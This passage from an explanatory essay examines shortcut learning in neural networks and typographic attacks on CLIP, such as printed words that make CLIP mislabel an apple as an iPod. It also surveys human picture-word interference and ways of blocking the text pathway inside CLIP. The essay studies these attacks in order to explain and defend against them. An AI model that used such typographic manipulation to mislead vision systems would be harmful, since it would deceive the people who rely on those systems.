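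Kauffmann and colleagues repaired the truck classifier without retraining CLIP by switching off the channels in an early layer that responded most to text. Accuracy with the logo rose from 80.5 to 85.0 percent, while accuracy without it hardly changed, at 85.2 percent. The same repair would probably reduce accuracy on a task that requires reading.

### What would show a shared concept

The classifier could use the tag on the horse photographs without reading the words on it. The tag named the photograph's source, not the animal, and any other mark that appeared mainly on horse photographs could have worked as well. Similarly, the network could use the metal token on the X-rays to identify a hospital even if it had not learned that the token distinguished left from right.

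Even a single pixel can serve as a shortcut. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in every CIFAR-10 training picture, using the same position and colour for all the pictures in a class. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures classified only 15.6 percent of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 94.0 percent after normal training. When the researchers put each class's pixel on pictures from other classes, the network's answer matched the pixel's class 72 percent of the time.

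A model's reliance on text therefore doesn't show that the text and the object share a representation. Even CLIP's error with the trucks doesn't show this, because the classifier on top of CLIP learned from labelled truck photographs, some of which had logos, and could have learned to associate a logo's appearance with garbage trucks. The result does show that CLIP's encoder makes text prominent enough for such a classifier to use.

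Three explanations of a successful attack need to be distinguished. The model may have learned a mark by its appearance. It may connect the word's meaning with the label, but process the word and the object separately until the final score. Or the two may share a representation before that point. The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Test | Mark learned by appearance | Separate routes to the label | Shared representation |
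| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use a differently spelled word with the same meaning | Attack fails | Attack works | Attack works |
| Use a nonsense string in the same style | Attack may work | Attack fails | Attack fails |
| Switch off early units that respond to letters | Attack fails | Attack fails | Attack fails |
| Switch off later units that respond to photographs of the object | Attack works | Attack works | Attack weakens |

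Changing the word can rule out the first explanation. The "meow" and dollar-sign attacks on CLIP come close to such a test. But this test can't fully distinguish between the other two explanations, because a model with separate routes could also connect a word's synonyms with the right label.

The third test can't distinguish between the three explanations. Printed text has to pass through units that detect letters however the model processes it later, so the repair of the truck classifier would have worked under any of them.

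The last test is the most informative. Researchers would identify the relevant units using photographs without text, switch them off, and check whether the model became worse at both recognising the object and responding to its written name. They would also have to check that other objects and words were largely unaffected, because damaging a network at random can also weaken an attack.

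## Small experiments in which the shortcut is built in

To separate the effects of predictivity and availability, researchers generate artificial data in which they control both.

### Two cues with known strengths

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann and colleagues gave every example two hidden numbers, which can be called the core cue and the easy cue. Both tend to be positive when the right answer $y$ is +1 and negative when it is −1. More exactly, each number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on $y\mu$. The distance $\mu$ determines the predictivity:

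$$\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt 2}\right)\right).$$

The core cue had a predictivity of 0.9, which corresponds to a $\mu$ of 1.28. The easy cue's predictivity ranged up to the same level.

The network does not receive these two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_{\text{core}}\,z_{\text{core}}\,w_{\text{core}} + \alpha_{\text{easy}}\,z_{\text{easy}}\,w_{\text{easy}},$$

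where each $w$ is a random direction of length one and each $\alpha$ sets how strongly the cue appears in the input. Raising $\alpha_{\text{easy}}$ makes the easy cue more available without making it more informative, since an ideal classifier could simply divide by $\alpha_{\text{easy}}$.

After training, the researchers tested the network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two cues. On half of the grid the cues point to different answers. Let $\hat y_i$ be 1 if the network puts combination $i$ in the positive class and 0 otherwise. Its reliance on the easy cue is

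$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\operatorname{sign}(z_{\text{easy},i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\operatorname{sign}(z_{\text{core},i})\Big|\right).$$

A network that uses only the easy cue scores 1, one that uses only the core cue scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0. The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the score of the statistically best classifier. For example, if the best classifier scores −0.3 because the core cue is more predictive, and a network scores 0.2, the network's shortcut bias is 0.5.

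When the two cues were equally predictive, networks with eight layers favoured the more available one. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when it was less predictive, and one such network had a bias of 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, had little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. Linear networks came so close to the best classifier for these data partly because that classifier is also linear.

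Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square, using the colour of each shape as a cue. A ResNet-18 favoured the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. Small cues can also be available if they stand out. Wu and colleagues used a single pixel as a shortcut, choosing its position and colour to stand out consistently from the original pictures.

Availability also matters in more realistic pictures. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, a ResNet-18 relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. This reliance fell when the researchers enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or turned the background grey.

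### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of why nonlinear networks are biased. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a function $k(x,x')$ that measures how much a training step on example $x'$ changes the network's output for example $x$. In a very wide network the kernel hardly changes during training, so researchers can study it instead of the network.

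The kernel can be broken down into patterns, called eigenfunctions, which the network learns at different speeds. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* gives the standard result for training with squared error. After time $t$, the share of the error that remains along pattern $i$ is

$$e^{-\eta\lambda_i t},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ is the pattern's eigenvalue. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, the second still has 63 percent of its error when the first is down to 1 percent.

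For a linear network, the kernel is the dot product $x\cdot x'$. Hermann and colleagues assume that the examples of each class lie close together, so only one pattern has an eigenvalue above zero. This pattern measures how far an example lies along the line between the two class centres. Because there is only one such pattern, making one cue slightly more available can change the overall size of the learned function but not its shape, so neither cue gains an advantage.

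A network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, has two such patterns. One changes sign when the input does, and the other stays the same. Making a cue more available now changes the proportions in which the network mixes the two patterns, and therefore the shape of the function. Hermann and colleagues show that the network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product $\alpha\mu$. The easy cue can therefore make up for lower predictivity with more amplification. Compared with a core cue that has a predictivity of 0.9, the formula implies these break-even points:

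| Predictivity of the easy cue | $\mu$ | Amplification at which it draws level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.0 times the core cue's |
| 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.2 times |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.5 times |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | 2.4 times |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 5.1 times |

Hermann and colleagues prove the bias only for very wide two-layer networks, using an approximation of the ReLU kernel, although they call it an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures. The difference between the cues appears only in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the proof shows the direction of the bias but little about its size. In their own artificial data, the examples of a class also do not lie close together, since their spread (1) is nearly as large as the class centre's distance from zero (1.28).

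*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* drops this last assumption and finds that linear networks can also depend heavily on a shortcut. It divides the training data into groups, such as water birds on water and water birds on land. If the groups have equal spread $\sigma^2$ and their centres lie at right angles to each other at distance $m$ from zero, the weight that a trained linear network gives to the direction of group $k$ has the size

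$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k m}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k m^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the group's share of the data. Take $m=1$, a common group with 45 percent of the examples and an exceptional one with 5 percent. With no spread, both weights are 1. With a spread of 1, they are 0.31 and 0.05, so the common group counts about six times as much.

The two results are compatible. The weights in the formula are those of the best linear fit to the training data, and Hermann and colleagues count a network's reliance on the shortcut as bias only when it exceeds the best classifier's. A linear network can therefore be unbiased in their sense and still fail on birds in unusual places.

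Backgrounds and colours also account for much of the variation in raw pixels, which may help networks learn them early. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) found that colour alone accounted for 25 percent of the pixel variance in a set of handwritten digits where colour predicted the class 90 percent of the time.

### Simple cues that displace better ones

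A cue's availability can also depend on how complicated a rule the network has to learn to use it. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs to use it as well as possible. A simple cue separates the classes with one threshold, while a "5-slab" cue needs four pieces because the two classes alternate in five bands as the cue's value increases.

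In one experiment, researchers trained networks on data with one simple cue and many complex "5-slab" cues, each enough on its own to identify the class every time. To find out which cues a network used, they shuffled the values of certain cues between examples, which removed the connection between those cues and the right answer. When they shuffled the simple cue, the network did no better than guessing. When they shuffled all the complex cues instead, its performance didn't change, even when there were 249 of them. The networks were able to learn the complex cues, because they reached 100 percent accuracy when trained on data without the simple one.

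Images gave the same result. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Several standard networks, including a ResNet-50, used only the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when given only the photographs.

In another experiment, the simple cue was right 95 percent of the time, while every complex cue, now with seven bands, was always right. The networks still used only the simple cue and reached about 95 percent accuracy on new data. An extensive search over training settings did not help. Neither combining several networks nor training on adversarial examples removed the preference for the simple cue in these datasets, though Shah and colleagues note that some other variant of training might.

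Such total reliance may be less common outside artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers had shown it on partly artificial datasets because cues are easier to define there. The CLIP models in *SCAM* were misled by many of the words but still named the object in a large share of the attacked photographs, so they cannot have been using the words alone.

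Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a more gradual trade-off. Their inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. A network could read the easy cue from the first half with a weighted sum, but the hard cue in the second half required a nonlinear combination of digits. The hard cue's predictivity was fixed at 0.9, while the easy cue's varied. The network used the hard cue when the easy one was barely predictive, but when the easy cue's predictivity was 0.8, the network already used that instead, even though the hard cue was still more predictive.

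### What remains of the unused cue

A repair can make a network use the object instead of the word only if information about the object survives training. Hermann and Lampinen tested what survives by fitting simple classifiers to networks' internal activity on pictures that varied in shape, texture and colour.

Colour was the easiest property to recover from the networks even before training, followed by shape and then texture. When two properties predicted the class equally well, the trained networks favoured them in the same order. Shape came before texture here, unlike in many ImageNet networks, so which of the two is easier depends on the pictures. Training sometimes partly suppressed the less favoured property, making it harder to recover than before, even though it predicted the class perfectly.

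The results for strings of ones and zeros were less encouraging. The easy cue remained recoverable even when it was useless, but the hard cue was reliably recoverable only if the network was using it. Otherwise, individual digits from the hard cue's half of the string were still recoverable, but the combination that formed the cue was not reliably so. Repairing a network may therefore require teaching it a difficult cue again from its parts. This is probably a smaller problem for CLIP, which keeps much of the information about an object even when the label on it determines the answer.

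A network can also use a cue without giving it a large share of the representation. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to report both the easy and the hard cue, and its internal activity closely resembled that of a network trained on the easy one alone. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) confirms that such imbalances remain after a network has learned all the cues. According to *Representation biases* (2025), teaching the hard cue first narrows the gap, but learning order does not fully explain it. If print is the easier cue for CLIP, researchers who compare its overall response to pictures and words could therefore overestimate how much of a concept consists of print.

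### Reliable cues early in training

If networks learn easy cues first, making those cues unreliable at the start might prevent the shortcut. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested this by laying artificial textures over CIFAR-10 photographs. Each of the ten classes had its own texture, and the researchers varied how often the texture matched the object. They then trained the networks further on pictures in which the texture was a highly reliable cue. The table shows what two small networks did, on average, when texture and object conflicted:

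| Early match between texture and object | Named the object, before further training | Named the texture, before | Named the object, after one epoch | Named the texture, after one epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 29.0% | 1.7% | 94.1% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

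An unreliable texture protected the networks at first, but one epoch (one pass through the training pictures) with a reliable texture removed most of the benefit. After 48 epochs, all the networks always named the texture.

The benefit lasted longer in a similar experiment with handwritten digits. After one epoch of further training, a small convolutional network still named the digit in 63.3 percent of conflicts when the early match had been 25 percent, but in only 12.5 percent when it had been 75 percent. So early training can have a lasting effect, but it doesn't reliably protect a network from a strong cue that comes later. Wu and colleagues likewise found that a ResNet-18 came to rely mainly on their single pixel even after first learning from normal pictures.

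Results on other tasks suggest that early training can have lasting effects. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) studies networks that combine two views of a scene and concludes that the first phase of training determines how well they combine them. This is compatible with a network learning a simple cue late in training, which may be easy even if learning to combine two sources at that stage is hard.

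A classifier relies less on a shortcut when the cue is unreliable in training than when the pictures are merely degraded. Park and colleagues compared two classifiers trained on the output of the same frozen image transformer. The first was trained on pictures whose texture matched the object half the time, and the second on degraded pictures whose texture always matched. They were almost equally accurate on pictures like those in their training sets (89.4 and 89.1 percent). When the texture conflicted with the object, the first identified the object correctly in 72.5 percent of cases and the second in 3.7 percent. Because both used the same encoder, its output must have contained enough information about the object, but the second classifier did not use it.

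All these textures were artificial, and the networks trained from scratch were small. If the result carries over to CLIP, a model trained only on pictures without text might soon follow printed words again after further training on ordinary captioned pictures.

### A score that combines pictures and print

In these experiments, the cues compete to determine an answer. A simple model can show what happens when they contribute to the same concept. The model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a description of how CLIP computes its answers. Let the score for concept $c$ be

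$$S_c = a\,v_c + b\,t_c,$$

where $v_c$ is the visual evidence for the concept, $t_c$ is the written evidence, and $a$ and $b$ are the weights that training has given them. The model chooses the concept with the highest score. Both kinds of evidence feed into one number, so the concept is shared in the simplest possible way.

Consider two pictures. One shows an apple with a large note that reads "iPod". The other shows a green glass bottle that looks like a wine bottle but has "olive oil" on it in small print. With $a=1$, the scores are:

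| Picture | Concept | $v$ | $t$ | Score with $b=0.5$ | Score with $b=2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple with note | Apple | 0.9 | 0 | **0.90** | 0.90 |
| Apple with note | iPod | 0.1 | 1 | 0.60 | **2.10** |
| Green bottle | Wine | 0.9 | 0 | **0.90** | 0.90 |
| Green bottle | Olive oil | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | **1.20** |

The written word wins if its advantage in print outweighs its disadvantage in looks:

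$$b\,(t_{\text{word}}-t_{\text{object}}) > a\,(v_{\text{object}}-v_{\text{word}}).$$

This happens for the apple when $b$ is above 0.8 and for the bottle when $b$ is above 1.4, so no fixed weight classifies both pictures correctly. A weight of 2 identifies the oil but labels the apple an iPod, while a weight of 0.5 identifies the apple but not the oil.

Training favours whichever weight suits most of the data. If 99 of 100 labelled pictures resemble the bottle and one resembles the apple, a weight of 2 gives the right answer for 99 of them, and a weight of 0.5 for only one. The higher weight is better for this training set, but it becomes a shortcut when people start attaching written notes to fruit.

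### Adding a gate

The error disappears if the weight of the print can depend on where the print is. Let

$$S_c = a\,v_c + g\,b\,t_c,$$

where the gate $g$ is 1 for print on packaging and 0.1 for a loose label. With $b=2$, the note now adds only 0.2 to the iPod's score, which comes to 0.3, well below the apple's 0.9. The bottle's scores do not change, so the model still recognises the olive oil. The gate doesn't have to be exact, either. Any value below 0.4 for the note and above 0.7 for the bottle gives the right answers.

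The concept is still shared, since a photograph of an iPod raises the same score as the word "iPod" on a box, and even the note raises it a little. The gate corrects the error without splitting the concept, as does subtracting the written evidence from the combined score, but the gate acts before the two kinds of evidence are combined. Refuting the necessity claim would still require finding a trained network that does something like this.

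Ordinary training does little to favor a gate. In the example with 99 bottles for every apple, a perfect gate would raise accuracy only from 99 to 100 percent. The network would also have to learn both what the print says and what it is attached to, which is probably harder than learning one fixed weight. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained learned a simple rule instead of a more complicated one, even though this lowered their accuracy by 5 percent. CLIP's training may favor a gate even less, because ignoring a loose label would make it harder to match the image to a caption that mentions the label.

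A gate can also become a shortcut. If a network learned to discount handwriting because handwritten notes were often misleading, it would make mistakes with jars of homemade jam, which often have correct handwritten labels. More varied examples of loose labels would help it learn the intended distinction only if they included cases in which handwriting was right and print was wrong.

### What the model leaves out

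The model starts with separate numbers for visual and written evidence, which a real network may not have. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) attributes unwanted entanglement between types of input to units that respond to several unrelated properties. If the same units carry $v$ and $t$, suppressing the written evidence will also suppress some of the visual evidence.

In CLIP, adding a label also changes the evidence from the picture. Because CLIP's image vectors all have the same length, when a word increases the vector's size in one direction, the rest of the vector must shrink overall. A label can therefore lower the score for "apple" as well as raise the one for "iPod". It may also cover part of the apple.

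The model also doesn't explain how training arrives at $a$ and $b$. Networks trained on several types of input together may rely too much on one and ignore the others, a problem that *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) analyses. A network that relied too much on print in this way would have a low $a$, and a gate that only reduced the influence of print would leave it with hardly any evidence about the object. Whether a gate would work in CLIP therefore depends on how separately CLIP processes print and how much it can recognise without print.

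## People and CLIP naming pictures with words printed on them

Like CLIP, people have neurons that respond to both a person's photograph and the person's written name, but people don't call an apple an iPod because it has a note on it with the word "iPod".

### Cells that respond to a face and a name

Some patients with drug-resistant epilepsy have electrodes in their brains for clinical reasons, and researchers can use these to record single cells while the patients are awake and looking at pictures. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported such recordings in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). According to *Perceptual and contextual awareness*, one cell responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and places. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand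 Cognition* adds that the cell did not respond when Aniston stood next to Brad Pitt, but did respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. The cell seems to have responded to people associated with Aniston as well as to Aniston herself, much as CLIP's Trump unit responds weakly to Mike Pence.

The cells were in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. In later recordings, the researchers showed patients three pictures of a person and the person's written name, and played the name spoken by a computer. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a cell that responded to all three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her name in both forms. The cell also responded, more weakly, to Whoopi Goldberg.

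Only some of the selective cells respond to written names. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of these also responded to the matching written name.

These recordings don't establish that people use the cells to name what they see. The cells respond about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, which may be too late to help people access its meaning. Research on picture naming generally assumes that this step happens within the first 200 milliseconds, according to *Picture naming in the context of semantically related distractors* (Bürki, Elbuy and colleagues, 2020). Naming times provide more direct evidence that words and pictures interact during naming.

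### How much a printed word slows people down

In the task that J. Ridley Stroop published in 1935, people see colour words printed in coloured ink, such as "red" in green, and name the colour of the ink. They take longer when the word names a different colour from the ink. In the similar picture-word interference task, people name a picture, such as one of a cat, while trying to ignore a word printed on it.

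Roelofs and Piai (2017), in *Distributional analysis of semantic interference in picture naming*, summarise the usual pattern. People name a picture of a cat more slowly with an unrelated word such as "shoe" than with a row of Xs, and more slowly still with a word from the same category, such as "dog". They are fastest when the word is "cat". The extra delay for "dog" compared with "shoe" is called semantic interference.

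The effect is small. Bürki and colleagues combined 162 data sets in which the word appeared at about the same time as the picture, and estimated that a related word delays naming by 21 milliseconds more than an unrelated one (95 percent credible interval 18 to 24). Average naming times with unrelated words ranged from 570 to 1,344 milliseconds across experiments, so the extra delay is typically a few percent. Most of the experiments they could check were too small to detect an effect of this size reliably.

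Hutson and Damian (2014), in *Semantic gradients in picture-word interference tasks*, found a larger delay. They had 26 students name 24 pictures, each with four different words. For a rake, the words were "carpet", "sword", "hatchet" and "shovel", from unrelated to very closely related:

| Printed word | Mean naming time | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated | 803 ms | 2.2% |
| Moderately related | 846 ms | 2.7% |
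| Closely related | 843 ms | 2.8% |
| Very closely related | 848 ms | 3.1% |

The errors in the last column include hesitations and missing answers, so the students said the wrong name even less often than that. A related word slowed them by about 40 milliseconds, but how closely it was related made little difference. One earlier experiment had found that more closely related words interfered more, and another had found that they interfered less.

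The effect of a printed word also depends on how it relates to the pictured object. A word that is only associated with the object, such as "cheese" on a picture of a mouse, tends to speed up naming.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the delay. On one account, the picture of a cat also activates related concepts such as dog. The printed word "dog" adds to that activation, so "dog" competes more strongly with "cat" when the person selects a name. On another account, the person has already prepared to say the printed word and must discard that response before naming the picture, which takes longer if the word belongs to the same category as the picture. On both accounts, the person processes the word's meaning and relates it to the picture before speaking.

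### Similar tests on CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues gave CLIP a version of Stroop's task, using zero-shot classification to sort coloured words by colour. CLIP had a very high error rate when the word and colour disagreed. Goh and colleagues point out that CLIP, unlike a person, cannot take longer over a harder item.

This test provides little evidence about shared meaning, because the images contained only a word, and "red" would be a reasonable caption for the word "red" in green letters.

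Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues adapted the picture-word task in *Language-biased image classification* (2022). They took 274 pictures from neuroscience experiments and printed each of 150 words on every one, in red letters across the middle. Twelve of the words named broad categories, such as "animal", and 138 named specific ones, such as "dog". CLIP then had to choose either among the broad categories or among the specific ones. The table shows how often its answer differed from its answer for the same picture without a word:

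| Printed word | Choosing a broad category | Choosing a specific category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad | 92.8% | 41.2% |
| Specific | 28.3% | 74.0% |

These figures are not error rates, since CLIP's original answer could also be wrong. When the printed word was among the options, nearly all of the new answers were that word.

In the other two cells, the printed word was not an option. When the picture had a specific word on it and the options were all broad categories, 36 percent of the changed answers matched the word's category, as when "dog" led to "animal". Choosing evenly among the other 11 categories would give 9 percent, so CLIP was using something about what the words meant. But some of the changes had nothing to do with meaning, since a random string of letters altered 18 percent of the answers in a separate test.

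### Whether relatedness mattered

Lemesle and colleagues then tested whether related words affected CLIP more than unrelated words, as they do people. They used word vectors from a separate language model to measure how similar each printed word was to CLIP's original answer. The similarities were about the same whether or not the answer had changed, so the interference did not depend on how related the word and the picture were. This held for all four combinations in the table, six versions of CLIP and several wordings of the descriptions.

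They use this result as part of their argument that words and things are represented separately, which would mean the error doesn't pass through a shared meaning. But the result alone doesn't support that conclusion, because a simple model with completely shared meanings also predicts it.

Suppose that a picture's vector equals the description vector of its true class, $t_a$, and that a printed word adds $\beta$ times the vector of the class it names, $t_b$. Both vectors have length one, and $c = t_a\cdot t_b$ measures how related the classes are. The scores are

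$$S_a = 1+\beta c, \qquad S_b = c+\beta,$$

and the difference between them is

$$S_b - S_a = (\beta-1)(1-c).$$

The printed word's class scores higher than the true class whenever $\beta$ is above 1, however related the two classes are. A related word's class starts with a score closer to that of the true class, but the word also raises the true class's score more than an unrelated word would, and the two effects cancel out.

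Relatedness does affect how narrowly the true class wins. Take a picture of a cat, with $\beta = 0.5$, a similarity of 0.6 between cats and dogs, and a similarity of 0.1 between shoes and either animal (all invented):

| Printed word | Cat | Dog | Shoe | Lead of "cat" over the runner-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| "shoe" | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| "dog" | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

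"Cat" scores highest every time, but the printed word "dog" halves its lead. If people take longer to choose when the lead is small, as the competition account holds, they will be slower with "dog" but still give the right name. The model does not explain why unrelated words also slow people down. A closer equivalent of the human experiments would therefore measure the lead of CLIP's top answer when the printed word doesn't change that answer. Lemesle and colleagues found from CLIP's probabilities that a word was more likely to change an answer CLIP had been unsure of, but they did not use this measure to compare related with unrelated words.

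Their measure of relatedness was also rough. Vectors learned from text tend to be similar for "mouse" and "cheese", although such pairs affect people in the opposite way to pairs like "cat" and "dog".

A comparison of the image vectors themselves provides stronger evidence. Without words, pictures of the same broad kind, such as faces or animals, had similar vectors. Printing "animal" on all the pictures made them more similar to one another, but the grouping stayed much the same, and printing "person" instead gave almost the same pattern. If the word and the animals shared a representation, pictures with "animal" on them should have been especially similar to ordinary pictures of animals, but they were not.

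This counts against complete sharing, but partial sharing could be hard to see in such a comparison because CLIP's strong response to the mere presence of text may hide a smaller shift towards animals. The units that Goh and colleagues found suggest that some meaning is shared. CLIP's errors most likely come partly from shared meaning and partly from a separate response to print, but neither study measured the proportions.

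### Time, practice and instructions

People seem to be a counterexample to the necessity claim. Their naming times suggest that the meanings of words and pictures interact, and some of their brain cells respond to both, yet they almost always name the picture correctly. The claim is probably false if it covers every system with shared concepts. A defender can reply that people have advantages CLIP lacks, and that the claim still holds for networks like CLIP.

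One advantage people have over CLIP is that they have more than half a second to respond and may be able to notice and correct a mistake before speaking, while CLIP processes an image only once. Fuhrmeister and Bürki (2021), in *Distributional properties of semantic interference in picture naming*, sorted the responses in 54 data sets by speed. Related words added only 6 milliseconds to naming times in the fastest fifth of responses, compared with 48 in the slowest fifth. So at least on some trials, people can name a picture correctly without a long delay for correction. But the analysis included only correct answers, so it can't show how often people make mistakes when they hurry. An experiment with a very short deadline would be a fairer comparison with CLIP.

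People also get practice and feedback. In Hutson and Damian's experiment, the students first studied the pictures and their names. They then practised on every picture with an unrelated word printed on it, and the experimenter corrected any wrong names. CLIP gets no such training in zero-shot classification, and Goh and colleagues did not train their linear probe on pictures with misleading words. Practice might therefore explain some of the difference in errors, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since people seldom need training to tell an apple labelled "iPod" from an iPod.

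The third advantage is a clear task, because an experimenter tells people to name the picture and ignore the word, whereas CLIP gets only a list of descriptions. Lemesle and colleagues tried to make the task clearer by changing the descriptions. With specific words and specific categories, answers changed 74 percent of the time under the standard wording. Three wordings that mentioned a printed word but were about the picture lowered this to 63–70 percent, and three that were about the word raised it to 78–88 percent.

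Stating which word was on the picture, which a person doesn't need in order to ignore it, helped much more. It lowered the figure to 35 percent, the same as for broad words, which were not among the options. Most of the remaining changes may therefore have occurred because the print disturbed CLIP's reading of the picture in general, not because CLIP chose the printed word.

Instructions may also work differently in people than in CLIP. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, recorded 61 concept cells in twelve patients who were comparing pictures. A cell became more active when the patient attended to its concept. More than half of the cells also responded to pictures of other things, but only when the task required a comparison with the cell's own concept. The task thus changed the activity of the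 concept cells, whereas giving CLIP new descriptions leaves its image vector unchanged.

This difference supports the defender's reply, but it also weakens the claim that sharing causes the error. If people avoid the mistake because a task can control how much each cue contributes, then that control works something like the gate in the earlier model, which left the concept shared. We can't tell from the human evidence whether ordinary training would produce such a gate in a network.

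## Separating reading from object recognition inside CLIP

If written text and objects influence CLIP's output through different pathways, researchers should be able to block one pathway without disrupting the other. They have tried this by intervening on the final image embedding, on attention heads and on individual learned features.

### A projection that forgets spelling

CLIP's image encoder can sometimes match a photograph with a picture of the right word, but it can also read meaningless strings. When Materzyńska and colleagues showed CLIP pictures of random letters, it picked the right string from 20,000 options 61.8 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for real words.

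This suggested that spelling might have its own part of the image vector, which has 512 numbers in the version they used. To find that part, they trained a matrix $W$ that reduces the vector to fewer numbers. The penalty

$$\mathcal{R}(W)=\lVert I-WW^{\top}\rVert$$

keeps the rows of $W$ nearly perpendicular to each other and close to length one, so the matrix can drop directions but can't stretch the ones it keeps.

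Each training example combined an ImageNet photograph, its class name, a random string, a picture of that string, and the photograph with the string printed on it. Half of the strings were English words and half were random letters. One matrix was trained to discard spelling information. Its objective pulled the representations of the photographs with and without the string towards each other and towards the class name, and pushed the photograph with the string away from the string itself. A second matrix was trained to capture spelling information, with roughly the opposite objective.

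| Task | CLIP | Forgetting matrix | Spelling matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name the object in a photograph | 56.7% | 50.4% | 0.2% |
| Name the object under a printed string | 33.0% | 40.6% | 0.1% |
| Identify a real word from its picture | 76.3% | 1.4% | 91.9% |
| Identify a nonsense string from its picture | 61.9% | 0.1% | 88.2% |

The forgetting matrix kept 256 of the 512 dimensions and almost eliminated reading, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by only 6 points. The spelling matrix kept just 64 dimensions and read better than the full vector, but it recognised almost no objects. So most of the information about spelling in the finished vector lies in different directions from most of the information about objects. Without the penalty, the forgetting matrix recognised only 12.9 percent of the photographs.

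The printed strings lowered accuracy by 24 points in the original model and still lowered it by 10 points after the projection, even though the strings could hardly be identified from the projected vector. The strings may have caused part of the remaining drop by covering some of the picture.

The forgetting matrix raised accuracy from 49.4 to 77.2 percent on 180 photographs of everyday objects with words on sticky notes, although it was trained only on computer-generated text.

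Materzyńska and colleagues also used a program that adjusts an image until CLIP matches it with a given word. For words such as "peas" and "police", the images showed both what the word names and letters from the word. With the forgetting matrix, the letters disappeared and what the word names remained, though images for nonsense strings still had some text-like texture.

### Heads that carry print to the class token

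In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced where information about printed text enters the network, which a matrix applied to the final vector can't show. They studied five image transformers from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. They printed a wrong class name at a random place on each of a set of pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to predict the object and the other to predict the printed word.

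Information about the object built up gradually across layers, while information about the word was scarce in the first half of the network and then increased sharply. By the last layer, the word probe was over 99 percent accurate in all five models. Both probes usually improved after an attention step and got worse after the next step, which processes each position separately. This makes sense because the class token can receive information about the picture only through attention heads.

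To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained very little of it. For each photograph, let $A_t$ be the weight that a head gives to patch $t$ when it updates the class token. The share of this attention that falls on text is

$$\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}}A_t}{\sum_{t}A_t},$$

and adding it up over all the photographs gives the head's typographic attention score. The text covered the two lowest rows of patches. In a model with 16 rows, a head that spread its attention evenly would therefore have a share of 0.125. Most heads showed no preference for the text, but a few, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average. The word probe began to improve rapidly only after the first of these heads.

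A head with a high score may not contribute to the error, since it may attend to text but pass on little of it. Hufe and colleagues therefore went down the ranking and switched heads off one at a time, deleting what each head adds to the class token and leaving the patches unchanged. They kept a head off only if this raised accuracy on the pictures with wrong words. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures would have fallen by a full point, or when ten heads in a row had failed to help. They ended up switching off 4.5 to 10.1 percent of the heads, depending on the model.

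Hufe and colleagues also manipulated the selected heads more gradually. When a head puts some of its attention on the class token itself, it passes on less from the picture. They set this weight to a value $\alpha$ and rescaled the weights on the patches to sum to $1-\alpha$. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the probability of the printed word fell and that of the object rose. Because nothing else changed, this shows that the heads cause part of the error by moving information from the patches to the class token.

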